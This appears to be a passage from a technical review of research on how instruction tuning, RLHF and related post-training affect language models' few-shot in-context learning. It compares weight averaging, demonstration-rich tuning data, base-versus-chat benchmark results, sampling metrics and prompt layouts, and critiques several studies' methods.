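The pretraining mix requires the pretraining data, which many developers of open models don't publish. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the mix with methods that don't need this data. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model whose pretraining data is public. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce an instruction-tuned model θ<sub>0</sub>, then applied RLHF with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to produce θ.

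Most of their experiments used rejection sampling for RLHF. In each round, the language model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the language model trained on the chosen responses. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on multiple-choice questions that need common sense or school knowledge rose at first and then fell.

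Weight averaging takes place after this training has finished. It produces a new model with the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Each weight is a mixture of its values before and after RLHF, and α ranges from 0 (no RLHF) to 1 (full RLHF). Unlike β and γ, α can be changed without another training run.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights, training only small added matrices (LoRA), and penalising changes to the model's outputs. They also tried a moving average of the weights during training and, with PPO, three strengths of KL penalty. All the methods reduced the drop in benchmark performance, but they also reduced the reward. At a given level of reward, averaging kept more benchmark performance than nearly all the other methods.

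They also tested mixing pretraining text into RLHF, which they call replay, using up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest the sample was too small to represent everything the model had learned, since its 400 million tokens were only about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data.

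Lin and colleagues' version of replay was probably weaker than OpenAI's. Four examples per response was the ratio at which OpenAI saw the pretraining loss rise, and Lin and colleagues set the weight of replay only through the amount of text, without a separate multiplier like OpenAI's 27.8. The two training losses differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result doesn't show that a well-tuned PPO-ptx would lose to averaging. Replay also beat averaging on reading comprehension, where OpenAI had needed it most.

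The effect of averaging varied by layer. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They explain this with a simplified model in which each network relies on a set of features, any of which can fail. Averaging two networks combines their features, which makes a joint failure less likely, but this only helps if the two tasks can use the same features. Early layers handle things like representing words, which matters both for translation and for producing responses that raters like.

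Heterogeneous model averaging gives each block of the model its own averaging ratio. It fixes the mean of the ratios and chooses the combination under which the merged model assigns the highest probability to responses from the RLHF model. Using more than three blocks gave slightly worse results, probably because the ratios overfitted to the reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-tuned model, the method raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate in a helpfulness test judged by GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These improvements over ordinary Zephyr are small. The GPT-4 test did not include plain averaging, so it can't show what the separate ratios contributed.

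Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which in their tests reduced the losses without hurting the reward. Their formula gives the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight in the merged model at that setting. It would be surprising if such a small share kept all the benefit, so anyone copying the setting would need to check the released code to see which model the 0.2 refers to.

The study is only indirect evidence about few-shot use, because its description of the experimental settings gives the datasets and measures but not the number of demonstrations in the prompts. Lin and colleagues write that they measure the alignment tax (the performance lost through tuning towards human preferences) much as OpenAI did, but OpenAI compared its models with base GPT-3, and they compare θ with θ<sub>0</sub>. Their measure therefore excludes any performance lost during instruction tuning, such as the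 loss OpenAI's 175B SFT model had on SQuADv2, and it is not obvious how averaging with θ<sub>0</sub> could restore it. Partial adaptation, which the next section covers, averages with the base model instead.

### Demonstrations in the tuning data

If tuned models use demonstrations poorly because tuning data rarely contains demonstrations, the obvious remedy is to add them, as OpenAI did when instruction-tuning InstructGPT.

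*MetaICL* (2021) describes an early version, in which the training prompts contained demonstrations but no instructions. The researchers tuned GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) and used 142 tasks, 52 of them as test targets. The tuned model did better than the same model given demonstrations without this training, and it matched or beat models eight times its size. It also did better than a model tuned on many tasks and then tested zero-shot, so exposure to many tasks did not fully explain the result. Each demonstration lengthens the prompt, so the method takes more compute in both training and use.

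Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, measured what happens when the tuning data contains both kinds of prompt. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on more than 1,800 tasks, with zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and prompts that ask for chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. They then repeated the tuning without the few-shot prompts. Each cell gives the zero-shot score, the few-shot score and the gain from demonstrations:

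| Test | Full mixture | Without few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in the tuning | 73.8 → 74.8 (+1.0) | 72.5 → 62.2 (−10.3) |
| Chain-of-thought tasks | 35.8 → 34.1 (−1.7) | 38.9 → 28.6 (−10.3) |
| MMLU | 50.3 → 52.4 (+2.1) | 47.3 → 38.7 (−8.6) |
| BBH | 26.2 → 39.3 (+13.1) | 27.6 → 30.8 (+3.2) |
| BBH with chain of thought | 33.9 → 35.2 (+1.3) | 18.6 → 23.3 (+4.7) |

Removing the few-shot prompts lowered every few-shot score by 5.5 to 13.7 points. On three of the five tests, the model then scored lower with examples in the prompt than without them. The difference on MMLU was 8.6 points, although neither MMLU nor BBH was part of the tuning data.

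Longpre and colleagues report that tuning on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved performance with both, though they had expected a trade-off, especially in a model this small. Adding as little as 5% few-shot prompts raised zero-shot scores considerably, and the best mixtures contained 10% to 90%. The few-shot improvement is very well supported, but the evidence for the zero-shot improvement is less consistent. Two of the five zero-shot scores in the table are higher without the few-shot prompts, and the largest improvement comes from a single test. The table also has no scores for T5 before tuning, so it shows which tuning data is better for few-shot use but not whether the tuned model outperforms the base model.

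*The Flan Collection* (2023) says that OpenAI's decision to mix zero-shot and few-shot prompts when training InstructGPT was underappreciated. *Orca* (2023) describes a model trained on GPT-4's explanations for tasks from the same Flan data. Its developers used only the zero-shot queries, so the model was not trained on the few-shot prompts that had protected few-shot scores.

In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate between English and five other European languages. They trained one version on plain translation requests and another on requests preceded by zero to five demonstrations, choosing the number at random. The table shows the 7B model's COMET scores on general text in four of the ten directions, without demonstrations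 and with five. COMET is an automatic metric trained to agree with human judgements.

| Direction | Base model | Tuned without demonstrations | Tuned with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 71.56 → 82.74 | 83.63 → 83.44 | 83.99 → 84.06 |
| English to French | 76.54 → 84.52 | 85.36 → 85.12 | 85.76 → 85.98 |
| English to Dutch | 73.99 → 83.12 | 83.10 → 82.99 | 83.45 → 83.60 |
| German to English | 87.23 → 88.06 | 88.66 → 88.53 | 88.67 → 88.69 |

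Alves and colleagues conclude that tuning without demonstrations degrades few-shot performance. On general text, such tuning removed the average gain from demonstrations but mostly did not lower the five-shot score. Averaged over all ten translation directions, demonstrations added 7.3 points for the base model and subtracted 0.1 after tuning, because the tuned model had learned to translate without them. The five-shot score rose from 85.7 to 86.1 on average and fell in only two directions, by at most 0.13 points.

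Five-shot scores fell further below zero-shot scores on medical, legal and other specialised text, where examples should be most useful because they show terminology and style. Alves and colleagues also counted the sentences that the model translated well without examples but almost completely wrongly with examples. For the 7B model on legal text, this happened with 2.7% of sentences after tuning without demonstrations and 0.05% after tuning with demonstrations. In one case the model turned an English sentence about racist abuse of Asian people into a Portuguese one about school holidays in Turkmenistan. Often it copied part of the prompt.

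Training with demonstrations raised five-shot scores to the zero-shot level or above, on both general and specialised text. It did not reduce zero-shot quality in these four translation directions. The model could also pick up terms from the prompt. In a legal text, it left the German abbreviation "GVO" untranslated without examples, but with them it wrote "GMOs", matching the reference translation. A mixture in which half of the training prompts had no demonstrations worked about as well, so the exact proportion doesn't seem critical.

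Symbol tuning, which a later section describes, also trains on prompts full of examples, but with a different aim.

### How zero-shot tuning can raise few-shot error

The Flan and translation results show that tuning on zero-shot prompts can make demonstrations hurt performance, but not how this happens. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) works out the exact mechanism for a very small model with a single layer of linear attention. Attention is how a language model combines information from different positions in its prompt, and the linear version omits a step that makes the mathematics hard.

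The model's task is regression. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers drawn from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the correct answer is *y* = θ<sup>⊤</sup>*x* plus some noise with variance σ². The vector θ defines the task. A demonstration is a pair (*x<sub>j</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*), and the prompt ends with a new *x* whose answer is missing and counts as zero. Leaving out the weights that stay at zero, the model predicts

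$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}\big(v^\top x_j+w\,y_j\big)\big(q+x_j^\top Q\,x\big)$$

where the sum runs over the *n* demonstrations and the new input. The second bracket sets how much attention each position gets, through *q* and *Q*. The first sets what the model reads there, through *v* and *w*, which belong to the value matrix.

Pretraining on many different tasks, each with a long list of demonstrations, leads to *v* = 0, *w* = 1, *q* = 0 and *Q* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>. The model then predicts using only the answers in the demonstrations, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one. With enough demonstrations, its prediction approaches θ<sup>⊤</sup>*x* for any task. It predicts zero when there are no demonstrations, because the prompt then contains no answers.

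Suppose someone tunes all the weights for zero-shot use on one task, θ<sub>0</sub>. To answer θ<sub>0</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*x* from *x* alone, the model has to store the task in *v* and make the attention the same for every input, which means *Q* = 0. Its zero-shot answers are then perfect, but when the prompt includes demonstrations again, every position gets equal attention, and the new input is only one of *n* + 1 positions. The others average out to zero, and so does the prediction. The model's few-shot error is then as high as if it always answered zero, even on the task it was tuned for.

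Lee and colleagues compare this with tuning only the value matrix. The table gives the error above the unavoidable σ², as a fraction of the error from always answering zero. The few-shot columns assume unlimited demonstrations, and −θ<sub>0</sub> is the task with the sign of every answer flipped.

| Training | Zero-shot, θ<sub>0</sub> | Few-shot, θ<sub>0</sub> | Few-shot, −θ<sub>0</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
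| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 2/(*d*+4) | 1/(*d*+4)² | 1/(*d*+4)² |
| Value matrix, zero-shot and few-shot loss | 2/(*d*+4) | 0 | 4/(*d*+4)² |

With the attention weights frozen, the best *v* is θ<sub>0</sub>/(*d*+4). The model still learns from demonstrations, but with a small, constant bias towards the task it was tuned on. For *d* = 20, zero-shot error is about 8% of its original level, and few-shot error is under 0.2%.

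In the last row, the tuning data includes demonstrations, but only for the target task. Training reduces *w* slightly below 1, so the stored answer and the demonstrations add up to exactly θ<sub>0</sub>. On the reversed task, the model gives the demonstrations too little weight, and the stored answer still pulls the result the wrong way. The error there is four times what it was without the few-shot loss, but still small, at about 0.7% for *d* = 20.

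A one-layer regression model is much simpler than a chatbot. Its pretrained version even does worse with a few demonstrations than with none, until there are about as many demonstrations as input dimensions. However, Lee and colleagues report experiments on synthetic and real data that agree with the theory's qualitative predictions. The predictions also fit the Flan results, where a model tuned only on zero-shot prompts did worse when given demonstrations.

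The theory supports spreading demonstrations over many tasks. A model tuned on one task can store part of the answer in its weights and rely less on the examples. Alves and colleagues tested only translation, so they couldn't have detected the loss in few-shot performance on other tasks. With more than 1,800 tasks, no single stored answer fits them all, so the model should continue to rely more on the examples. Longpre and colleagues found few-shot improvements on MMLU and BBH, which they excluded from their tuning data.

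## Base and chat versions of open models compared

Developers of open models usually publish the base model alongside the tuned one, so anyone can run the same few-shot test on both. The largest such comparison is *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which covers 18 pairs. The tuned model scored below its base in nine pairs and above it in the other nine.

### Eighteen pairs on 21 tasks

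The pairs come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. The 21 tasks include exam questions, common-sense reasoning, sentiment in financial news, arithmetic over tables and reading comprehension. Prompts contain 1 to 20 demonstrations, but 12 tasks use just one demonstration and only one task uses more than five, so the average result mostly reflects one-shot prompting.

İrsoy and colleagues used likelihood scoring for eight tasks, generation scoring for eleven, and both for the two BBH tasks. When they scored a task in several ways, they kept each model's highest result. On the multiple-choice tasks, this prevents one unsuitable prompt format from lowering a model's score. The eleven generation tasks had only one format each, with plain-text prompts, most of them ending in "Answer:", and no chat template. This may put tuned models at a disadvantage.

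The table gives 12 of the 18 pairs. Its last two columns concern mixtures of the two models, explained below.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | Best mixture (λ) | Win-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | −3.9 | 65.9 (2/8) | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | −1.1 | 61.9 (4/8) | −15.81 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | +1.9 | 62.4 (5/8) | −5.58 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | −1.9 | 70.4 (3/8) | −6.02 |
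| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | +0.8 | 71.3 (4/8) | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | +1.0 | 71.4 (5/8) | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | −3.3 | 58.6 (2/8) | −6.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | +1.8 | 59.5 (6/8) | −1.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | −2.3 | 67.4 (0) | – |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 51.1 | 49.1 | −2.0 | 52.7 (5/8) | −6.79 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | −0.3 | 57.9 (4/8) | −9.95 |
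| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | +0.9 | 61.5 (6/8) | −4.43 |

Over all 18 pairs, the tuned models score 0.3 points lower on average than the base models. The tuned model scores lower in all seven pairs released up to April 2024, but higher in nine of the 11 later pairs. The two exceptions are both OLMo models with 7 billion parameters.

Most of this seems to come from better tuning rather than better pretraining. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the base model's score hardly changed at either size, while the tuned model's score rose by 2.9 points at 8B and 3.2 at 70B. Between the two versions of Mistral 7B, the base model gained half a point and the tuned model gained 5.6. Developers may have learned to preserve few-shot performance, or they may have added training questions that resemble these tasks, which would raise the scores without making the models better at using demonstrations. İrsoy and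 colleagues ran no zero-shot tests, so their results don't show how much the demonstrations helped and can't distinguish between these explanations.

The trend may also depend on what a test measures. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which compares base and chat models on specialist knowledge, likewise reports a larger loss for Llama-2 7B than for Llama-3.1 8B. But it also finds a pronounced loss for Mistral 7B v0.3, where İrsoy and colleagues found an improvement.

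A small change in average score can also hide many changes on individual questions. If a tuned model fails 50 questions it used to answer correctly but correctly answers 50 it used to fail, its score stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these losses and gains separately. Tuning a base model on instructions or with reinforcement learning brought moderate to large improvements in maths and logic, with low to moderate forgetting.

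### Mixtures of a base and a tuned model

The main result of İrsoy and colleagues comes from averaging model weights, as Lin and colleagues did for RLHF, but they mixed each tuned model with its base model. Fleshman and Van Durme introduced this version in 2024 as partial adaptation. İrsoy and colleagues used the mixtures as a substitute for the intermediate checkpoints that developers rarely publish. They tried nine values of λ, the tuned model's share of the weights, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the tuned model) in steps of one eighth.

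For all 18 pairs, the best few-shot score came at a λ below 1, and for 17 of them the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned model. The result also holds for the nine pairs in which the tuned model outscores its base, so it doesn't mean that tuning lowers few-shot scores. If tuning only lowered scores, the base model would score highest in every pair, but it does so only for Mixtral 8x22B. That is also the only pair whose vocabularies differ, so some of the tuned model's weights have no counterpart to average with.

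The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight of the nine values of λ are below 1. If a model's nine scores differed only by chance, the best score would occur at a λ below 1 eight times out of nine, and this would happen for all 18 models about 12% of the time. The positions of the peaks are stronger evidence, because 17 of them lie between 2/8 and 6/8, whereas chance would scatter them over the whole range.

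The improvement is also somewhat overstated. On average, the best mixture beats the better of the two original models by 1.3 points, but İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same questions they report, which inflates its score. A rough calculation from the dataset sizes gives a standard error of about a third of a point for an average score. Leads of about half a point, as for OLMo 2 13B and Mistral 7B v0.3, could therefore come from the selection alone. The leads of 2.5 points for Llama-3 8B and 2.2 for OLMo 2 7B are too large to explain this way. Choosing λ on some of the tasks and testing it on the others would give a fairer estimate. Harmon found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting, which is another reason not to expect the same improvement on every test.

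The mixtures also follow instructions less well than the tuned models. İrsoy and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2.0, using GPT-4o to judge each model's answers to open-ended requests against GPT-4 Preview's, with a correction for length. At the λ with the best few-shot score, the mixture's win rate was lower than the tuned model's in all 17 pairs they could compare, typically by about 6.5 percentage points (range 0.9 to 16.6).

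A λ closer to 1 lowers the win rate much less, at least for large models. With a 1% relative drop in win rate, the few-shot score of Llama-2 70B can rise by 5.9%, to about 64.5, almost the base model's score. The rise is 4.9% for Llama-3 70B and only 1.7% for Llama-3.3 70B. Meta had already averaged checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3, and İrsoy and colleagues suggest that this may have provided some of the benefit.

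### Tuned models that need demonstrations

On the simplest view, tuning makes a model better without demonstrations and worse with them. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report nearly the opposite for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Their models include several from 2025, among them Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. Each cell gives the score without demonstrations, the score with eight and the gain, all with chain of thought:

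| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 → 83.25 (−3.25) | 84.84 → 85.82 (+0.98) |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 → 93.25 (+6.75) | 72.02 → 90.07 (+18.05) |
| Llama-3B | 56.71 → 73.92 (+17.21) | 61.86 → 81.27 (+19.41) |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 → 92.95 (−4.70) | 67.93 → 96.06 (+28.13) |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 → 96.21 (−1.51) | 67.02 → 97.42 (+30.40) |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 → 95.37 (+4.55) | 58.15 → 91.51 (+33.36) |
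| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 → 97.12 (+0.53) | 69.90 → 95.83 (+25.93) |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 → 97.88 (−0.98) | 67.63 → 95.83 (+28.20) |

Without demonstrations, the base model scores higher than the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With eight demonstrations, the base and tuned models each lead in four pairs, similar to the even split in the results of İrsoy and colleagues. In every pair, demonstrations add more to the tuned model's score than to the base model's. Demonstrations similarly made up for a large zero-shot loss on DROP in OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3.

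Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on demonstrations more than base models do. However, their zero-shot scores for tuned models look unreliable. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B scores 84.84, while the tuned Kimi-K2, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, scores 67.63. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8B and 14B models score about 17 points below the 0.6B model. Differences in mathematical ability can't explain this order, but problems with answer format could. Munjal and colleagues told the tuned models to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, whereas the base models could answer in any form and a small language model extracted the answer.

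On Math-500, a harder set of maths problems, the base Qwen3-14B's lead over the tuned version depends heavily on the grading program. It is 10.8 points with the standard program and 0.8 with another.

### What pass@20 favours

All these scores are pass@20, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*,

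$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

so a model that is right only one time in five would score almost 99% at *k* = 20. The metric rewards varied attempts. If all 20 are identical, pass@20 is no higher than the score for one attempt.

Munjal and colleagues generated far more varied answers from the base models than from the tuned ones. For the base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts the 20 answers with the 20 most probable first tokens and then continues each with the most probable token at every step. They sampled from the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At 0.05, it raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power, so a token half as probable as the leading one comes up about once for every million times the leading one does. Long answers can still diverge where two tokens are nearly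 tied, but for the most part the base models had 20 different attempts and the tuned models had little more than one. Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to see whether base models with stronger sampling could match tuned ones, and they leave testing both with the same method to future work.

Even when models get the same number of samples, a high *k* can favour the less-trained one. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares versions of Tülu 3.1, a tuned Llama-3.1 8B, on competition maths before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward depends on whether a program can confirm the answer. After RLVR, the model did better at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. *GPT-Fathom* found a similar reversal in coding between pass@1 and pass@100.

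Pass@20 therefore does not show that tuned models are worse at GSM8K in ordinary use, where a user sees one answer. The comparison between zero and eight demonstrations is more reliable, if sampling was the same in both conditions. It shows that these tuned models could still make good use of demonstrations, at least to avoid whatever went wrong without them.

### One demonstration in medical calculations

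MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, gives results closer to the simple view. Munjal and colleagues tested it without demonstrations and with one. The table shows the five larger models, again with chain of thought and pass@20:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 → 72.40 (+20.35) | 56.83 → 67.81 (+10.98) |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 → 79.08 (+8.97) | 60.17 → 76.22 (+16.05) |
| Llama3-70B | 51.67 → 61.60 (+9.93) | 44.89 → 42.50 (−2.39) |
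| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 → 78.99 (+16.00) | 65.81 → 74.79 (+8.98) |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 → 89.40 (+13.18) | 70.11 → 74.79 (+4.68) |

With one demonstration, the base model scored higher in all five pairs, and in four it also gained more from the demonstration. Munjal and colleagues think base models depend less on demonstrations. This fits the GSM8K results, where most of the larger base models were already above 96% and had almost no room to improve, but not the MedCalc results, where one demonstration raised the base models' scores by 9 to 20 points.

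The sampling probably accounts for much of the base models' lead here too. In three of MedCalc's seven categories (risk, severity and diagnosis), most answers are scores that a doctor adds up from a checklist. These are often small whole numbers, which twenty different attempts have a good chance of hitting. For these five models with one demonstration, the base model leads by 8 to 42 points in those categories. It leads by less than 9 points in laboratory calculations, where the answer is usually a specific measurement and much harder to hit by luck.

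The MedCalc figures for the three smaller models are less reliable because some look like copying errors. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one demonstration scores exactly the same in every category as the base Qwen3-8B with none. The base SmolLM-3B and the base Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical zero-shot scores in six of the seven categories.

### Which stage of tuning causes a change

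Comparing a base model with its final chat version can't show whether instruction tuning, preference tuning or later reinforcement learning caused the difference between them. A few developers, notably the OLMo and Tülu teams, publish a checkpoint after each stage.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests whether models can recall information from earlier in the prompt. The base version of OLMo-2-7B failed 194 times in 400. It failed 58 times after instruction tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, so most of the improvement came with instruction tuning. Recall is only one part of few-shot use, and the base model may have failed partly because it did not recognise the task.

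Reinforcement learning alone had a different effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the "RL-Zero" models in the Olmo 3 release, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Over 2,400 steps of this training on code, recall fell from 59% to 51%. A probe, a small classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal activations, showed no clear decline over the same steps. This was a single training run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on a narrow kind of task can make a model use its prompt less well without a comparable loss of the information in its activations.

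In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), DPO raised most few-shot scores of the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-1B. The paper compares the model before and after DPO on each of five existing preference datasets. Eight of the benchmarks used 3 to 25 demonstrations, which gives 40 comparisons. Scores rose in 33 of them, and the largest drop was 1.6 points. The results varied with the choice of preference data. With the data from Tülu, all eight scores rose, including GSM8K with five demonstrations (from 37.15 to 50.36) and ARC Challenge with 25 (from 38.14 to 43.60).

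*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) offers an account of what these stages might change. It treats a model as starting with a probability for each task it might face, called a prior, and updating these probabilities with every demonstration. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right task by some factor. If tuning cut the starting odds a thousandfold and each demonstration multiplied them by ten, three more demonstrations would make up for the loss. Such a change would lower performance most with a single demonstration, the condition in most of İrsoy and colleagues' tasks, and its effect would disappear with many.

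The researchers first experimented with small models that they had trained on artificial text from several random sources. Instruction tuning on one source shifted the models' prior towards that source, more readily in smaller models. DPO went further and also changed the models' knowledge of all the sources, including the one it was meant to favour. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. The tuned model did better overall, which agrees with its 1.9-point lead in İrsoy and colleagues' results. It was initially less likely to comply with harmful requests, but enough demonstrations overcame this. The researchers take this as evidence that real instruction tuning mainly changes the prior, although other curves fitted their data about as well as the Bayesian one.

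Some weaknesses in using demonstrations don't come from tuning. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 checkpoints from OLMo 3 Instruct, OLMo 3 Think and Tülu 3. Each prompt lists numbers from 1 to 16, each labelled 0 or 1. Most labels fit a rule that labels every number from some threshold upwards 1. A few labels at the top end break this rule, but an interval with an upper limit would explain them. Li and colleagues compared each model's predictions on this prompt with its predictions on a matched prompt where no interval explains the exceptions. They then divided the difference by the difference that exact Bayesian inference would give.

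With three exceptional numbers, the models made only 9% to 43% of the ideal adjustment. They responded to the exceptions as if the threshold had moved, and missed the interval. No stage of tuning changed this pattern, and RLVR changed none of the prediction measures, so the base models must have had the same weakness.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained small models on this task until they could use both kinds of rule, then trained them further on data with no interval rules. After 20,000 steps, the models behaved as if the prior probability of an interval had fallen from 0.25 to about one in 25 million. Replacing the usual training objective with a reward for correct labels made the predictions much more confident but did not change the prior. When Li and colleagues restored the original data and objective, the models recovered within 600 steps.

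## Whether the ability is lost or hidden by the prompt format

Studies of few-shot loss mostly give the same prompt to a base model and its tuned version and find that the tuned version scores lower. The argument from there to a lost ability is short:

1. The tuned model scores lower than its base model on a few-shot prompt.
2. The prompt and the scoring are equally fair to both models.
3. So tuning has removed some of the model's ability to learn from demonstrations.

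Testing two models on identical text can be unfair if one of them was last trained on a different kind of text. A bare list of tweets and labels resembles many of the web documents that a base model learned to continue. A chat model has since learned to answer messages, and the list doesn't mark where a message begins or whose turn it is. The chat model may therefore fail on this prompt even if it can still find the pattern.

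A base model can pick up a pattern from a table, a log file or a list of emails. If tuning confines this ability to a single layout, the model does seem to have lost something. But the loss is much smaller than if the ability were gone entirely, because the user can avoid it by changing the layout of the prompt.

### One task in three forms

Suppose the task is to label tweets, with two demonstrations before the tweet in question. A tester can present it as plain text, as one user message that contains everything, or as alternating turns in which the model seems to have answered the earlier tweets itself. The words are the same each time. The table shows which role each piece of text has:

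| Text | Plain text | One user message | Alternating turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tweet: Finally fixed my bike. Sentiment:" | none | user | user |
| "Positive" | none | user | assistant |
| "Tweet: My phone died halfway through the interview. Sentiment:" | none | user | user |
| "Negative" | none | user | assistant |
| "Tweet: The train was an hour late. Sentiment:" | none | user | user |
| The label the model should now write | none | assistant | assistant |

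The chat template turns these roles into markers around each message. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the result is still a single sequence of tokens, and two models tuned from the same base model may need different markers. For example, Mistral's own chat model and Zephyr were both tuned from Mistral 7B but have different templates.

The markers are often tokens that were absent from the base model's pretraining data. Anthropic's early format instead used the ordinary words "human" and "assistant" as labels. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's Qwen models, notes that a base model adapts to such labels easily but may confuse them with the same words elsewhere in a text. Qwen's developers therefore used special tokens that don't appear in pretraining. Either format is then unfair to one of the models, since the chat model isn't used to receiving requests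 as plain text and the template is new to the base model.

The template also affects whether the demonstrations appear to be the assistant's own earlier replies. In alternating turns, each "Positive" or "Negative" is where the model's replies were during tuning, so another one-word reply continues the pattern. In a single user message, the labels are part of the user's text and the assistant hasn't replied yet, so it could answer with either a label or a sentence about the tweet.

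All three forms are available in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that the program sends plain text unless the tester turns on the chat template. With the template on, the program presents demonstrations as alternating turns by default, but another option puts them in one message. The program inserts a space between "Answer:" and the answer in plain text, but not with a template. A tester can also write the beginning of the assistant's reply, such as "The answer is:", which makes the model less likely to add its own introduction.

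Hugging Face used this program for its now-archived Open LLM Leaderboard. Its *Leaderboards documentation* instructs users to switch on both the template and the alternating turns for tuned models. A user who couldn't reproduce some scores was advised to use both options or neither. The leaderboard therefore tested most chat models in the format they were tuned for, whereas OpenAI tested InstructGPT in plain text.

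### Measured differences between the forms

The layout of two examples can change which of two models scores higher. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, tested models on the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, averaging over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.2-3B beat the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points. With two solved questions written inline before each new one, its score dropped and it trailed by 16.6 points. The drop disappeared when Li and Ni supplied the two examples as earlier chat turns, so the inline result alone does not show that Llama-3.2-3B is bad at using demonstrations.

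This experiment comes close to showing directly that prompt layout can cause a few-shot loss. But Li and Ni compared different models with each other, not a tuned model with its base, so the experiment doesn't show how much of any published loss from tuning would disappear with a change of layout.

Alternating turns also did better in a related test of models that call external programs over several turns. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gave three Qwen models the interaction history either as separate turns or inside one user message. Separate turns raised accuracy by about 6–8%. The history contained real steps rather than worked examples, but the change in layout was the same.

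*CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation of Chinese-language ability, compared few-shot prompts written as one string with prompts arranged as a dialogue, and found that the format made little difference to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. This is slight evidence against the idea that prompt layout explains ChatGPT's supposed loss of in-context learning. It doesn't rule out a tendency to reply in the wrong form, which could persist in both layouts.

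Researchers also disagree about whether it is more natural to give a chat model demonstrations as past turns or in a single message. *C²LEVA* (2024), a benchmark for English and Chinese, presents each of its five demonstrations as a past turn because all the models it tests are chatbots. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) puts all its demonstrations in one user message because real users do this. That paper studies a smaller formatting choice, the character that separates one demonstration from the next.

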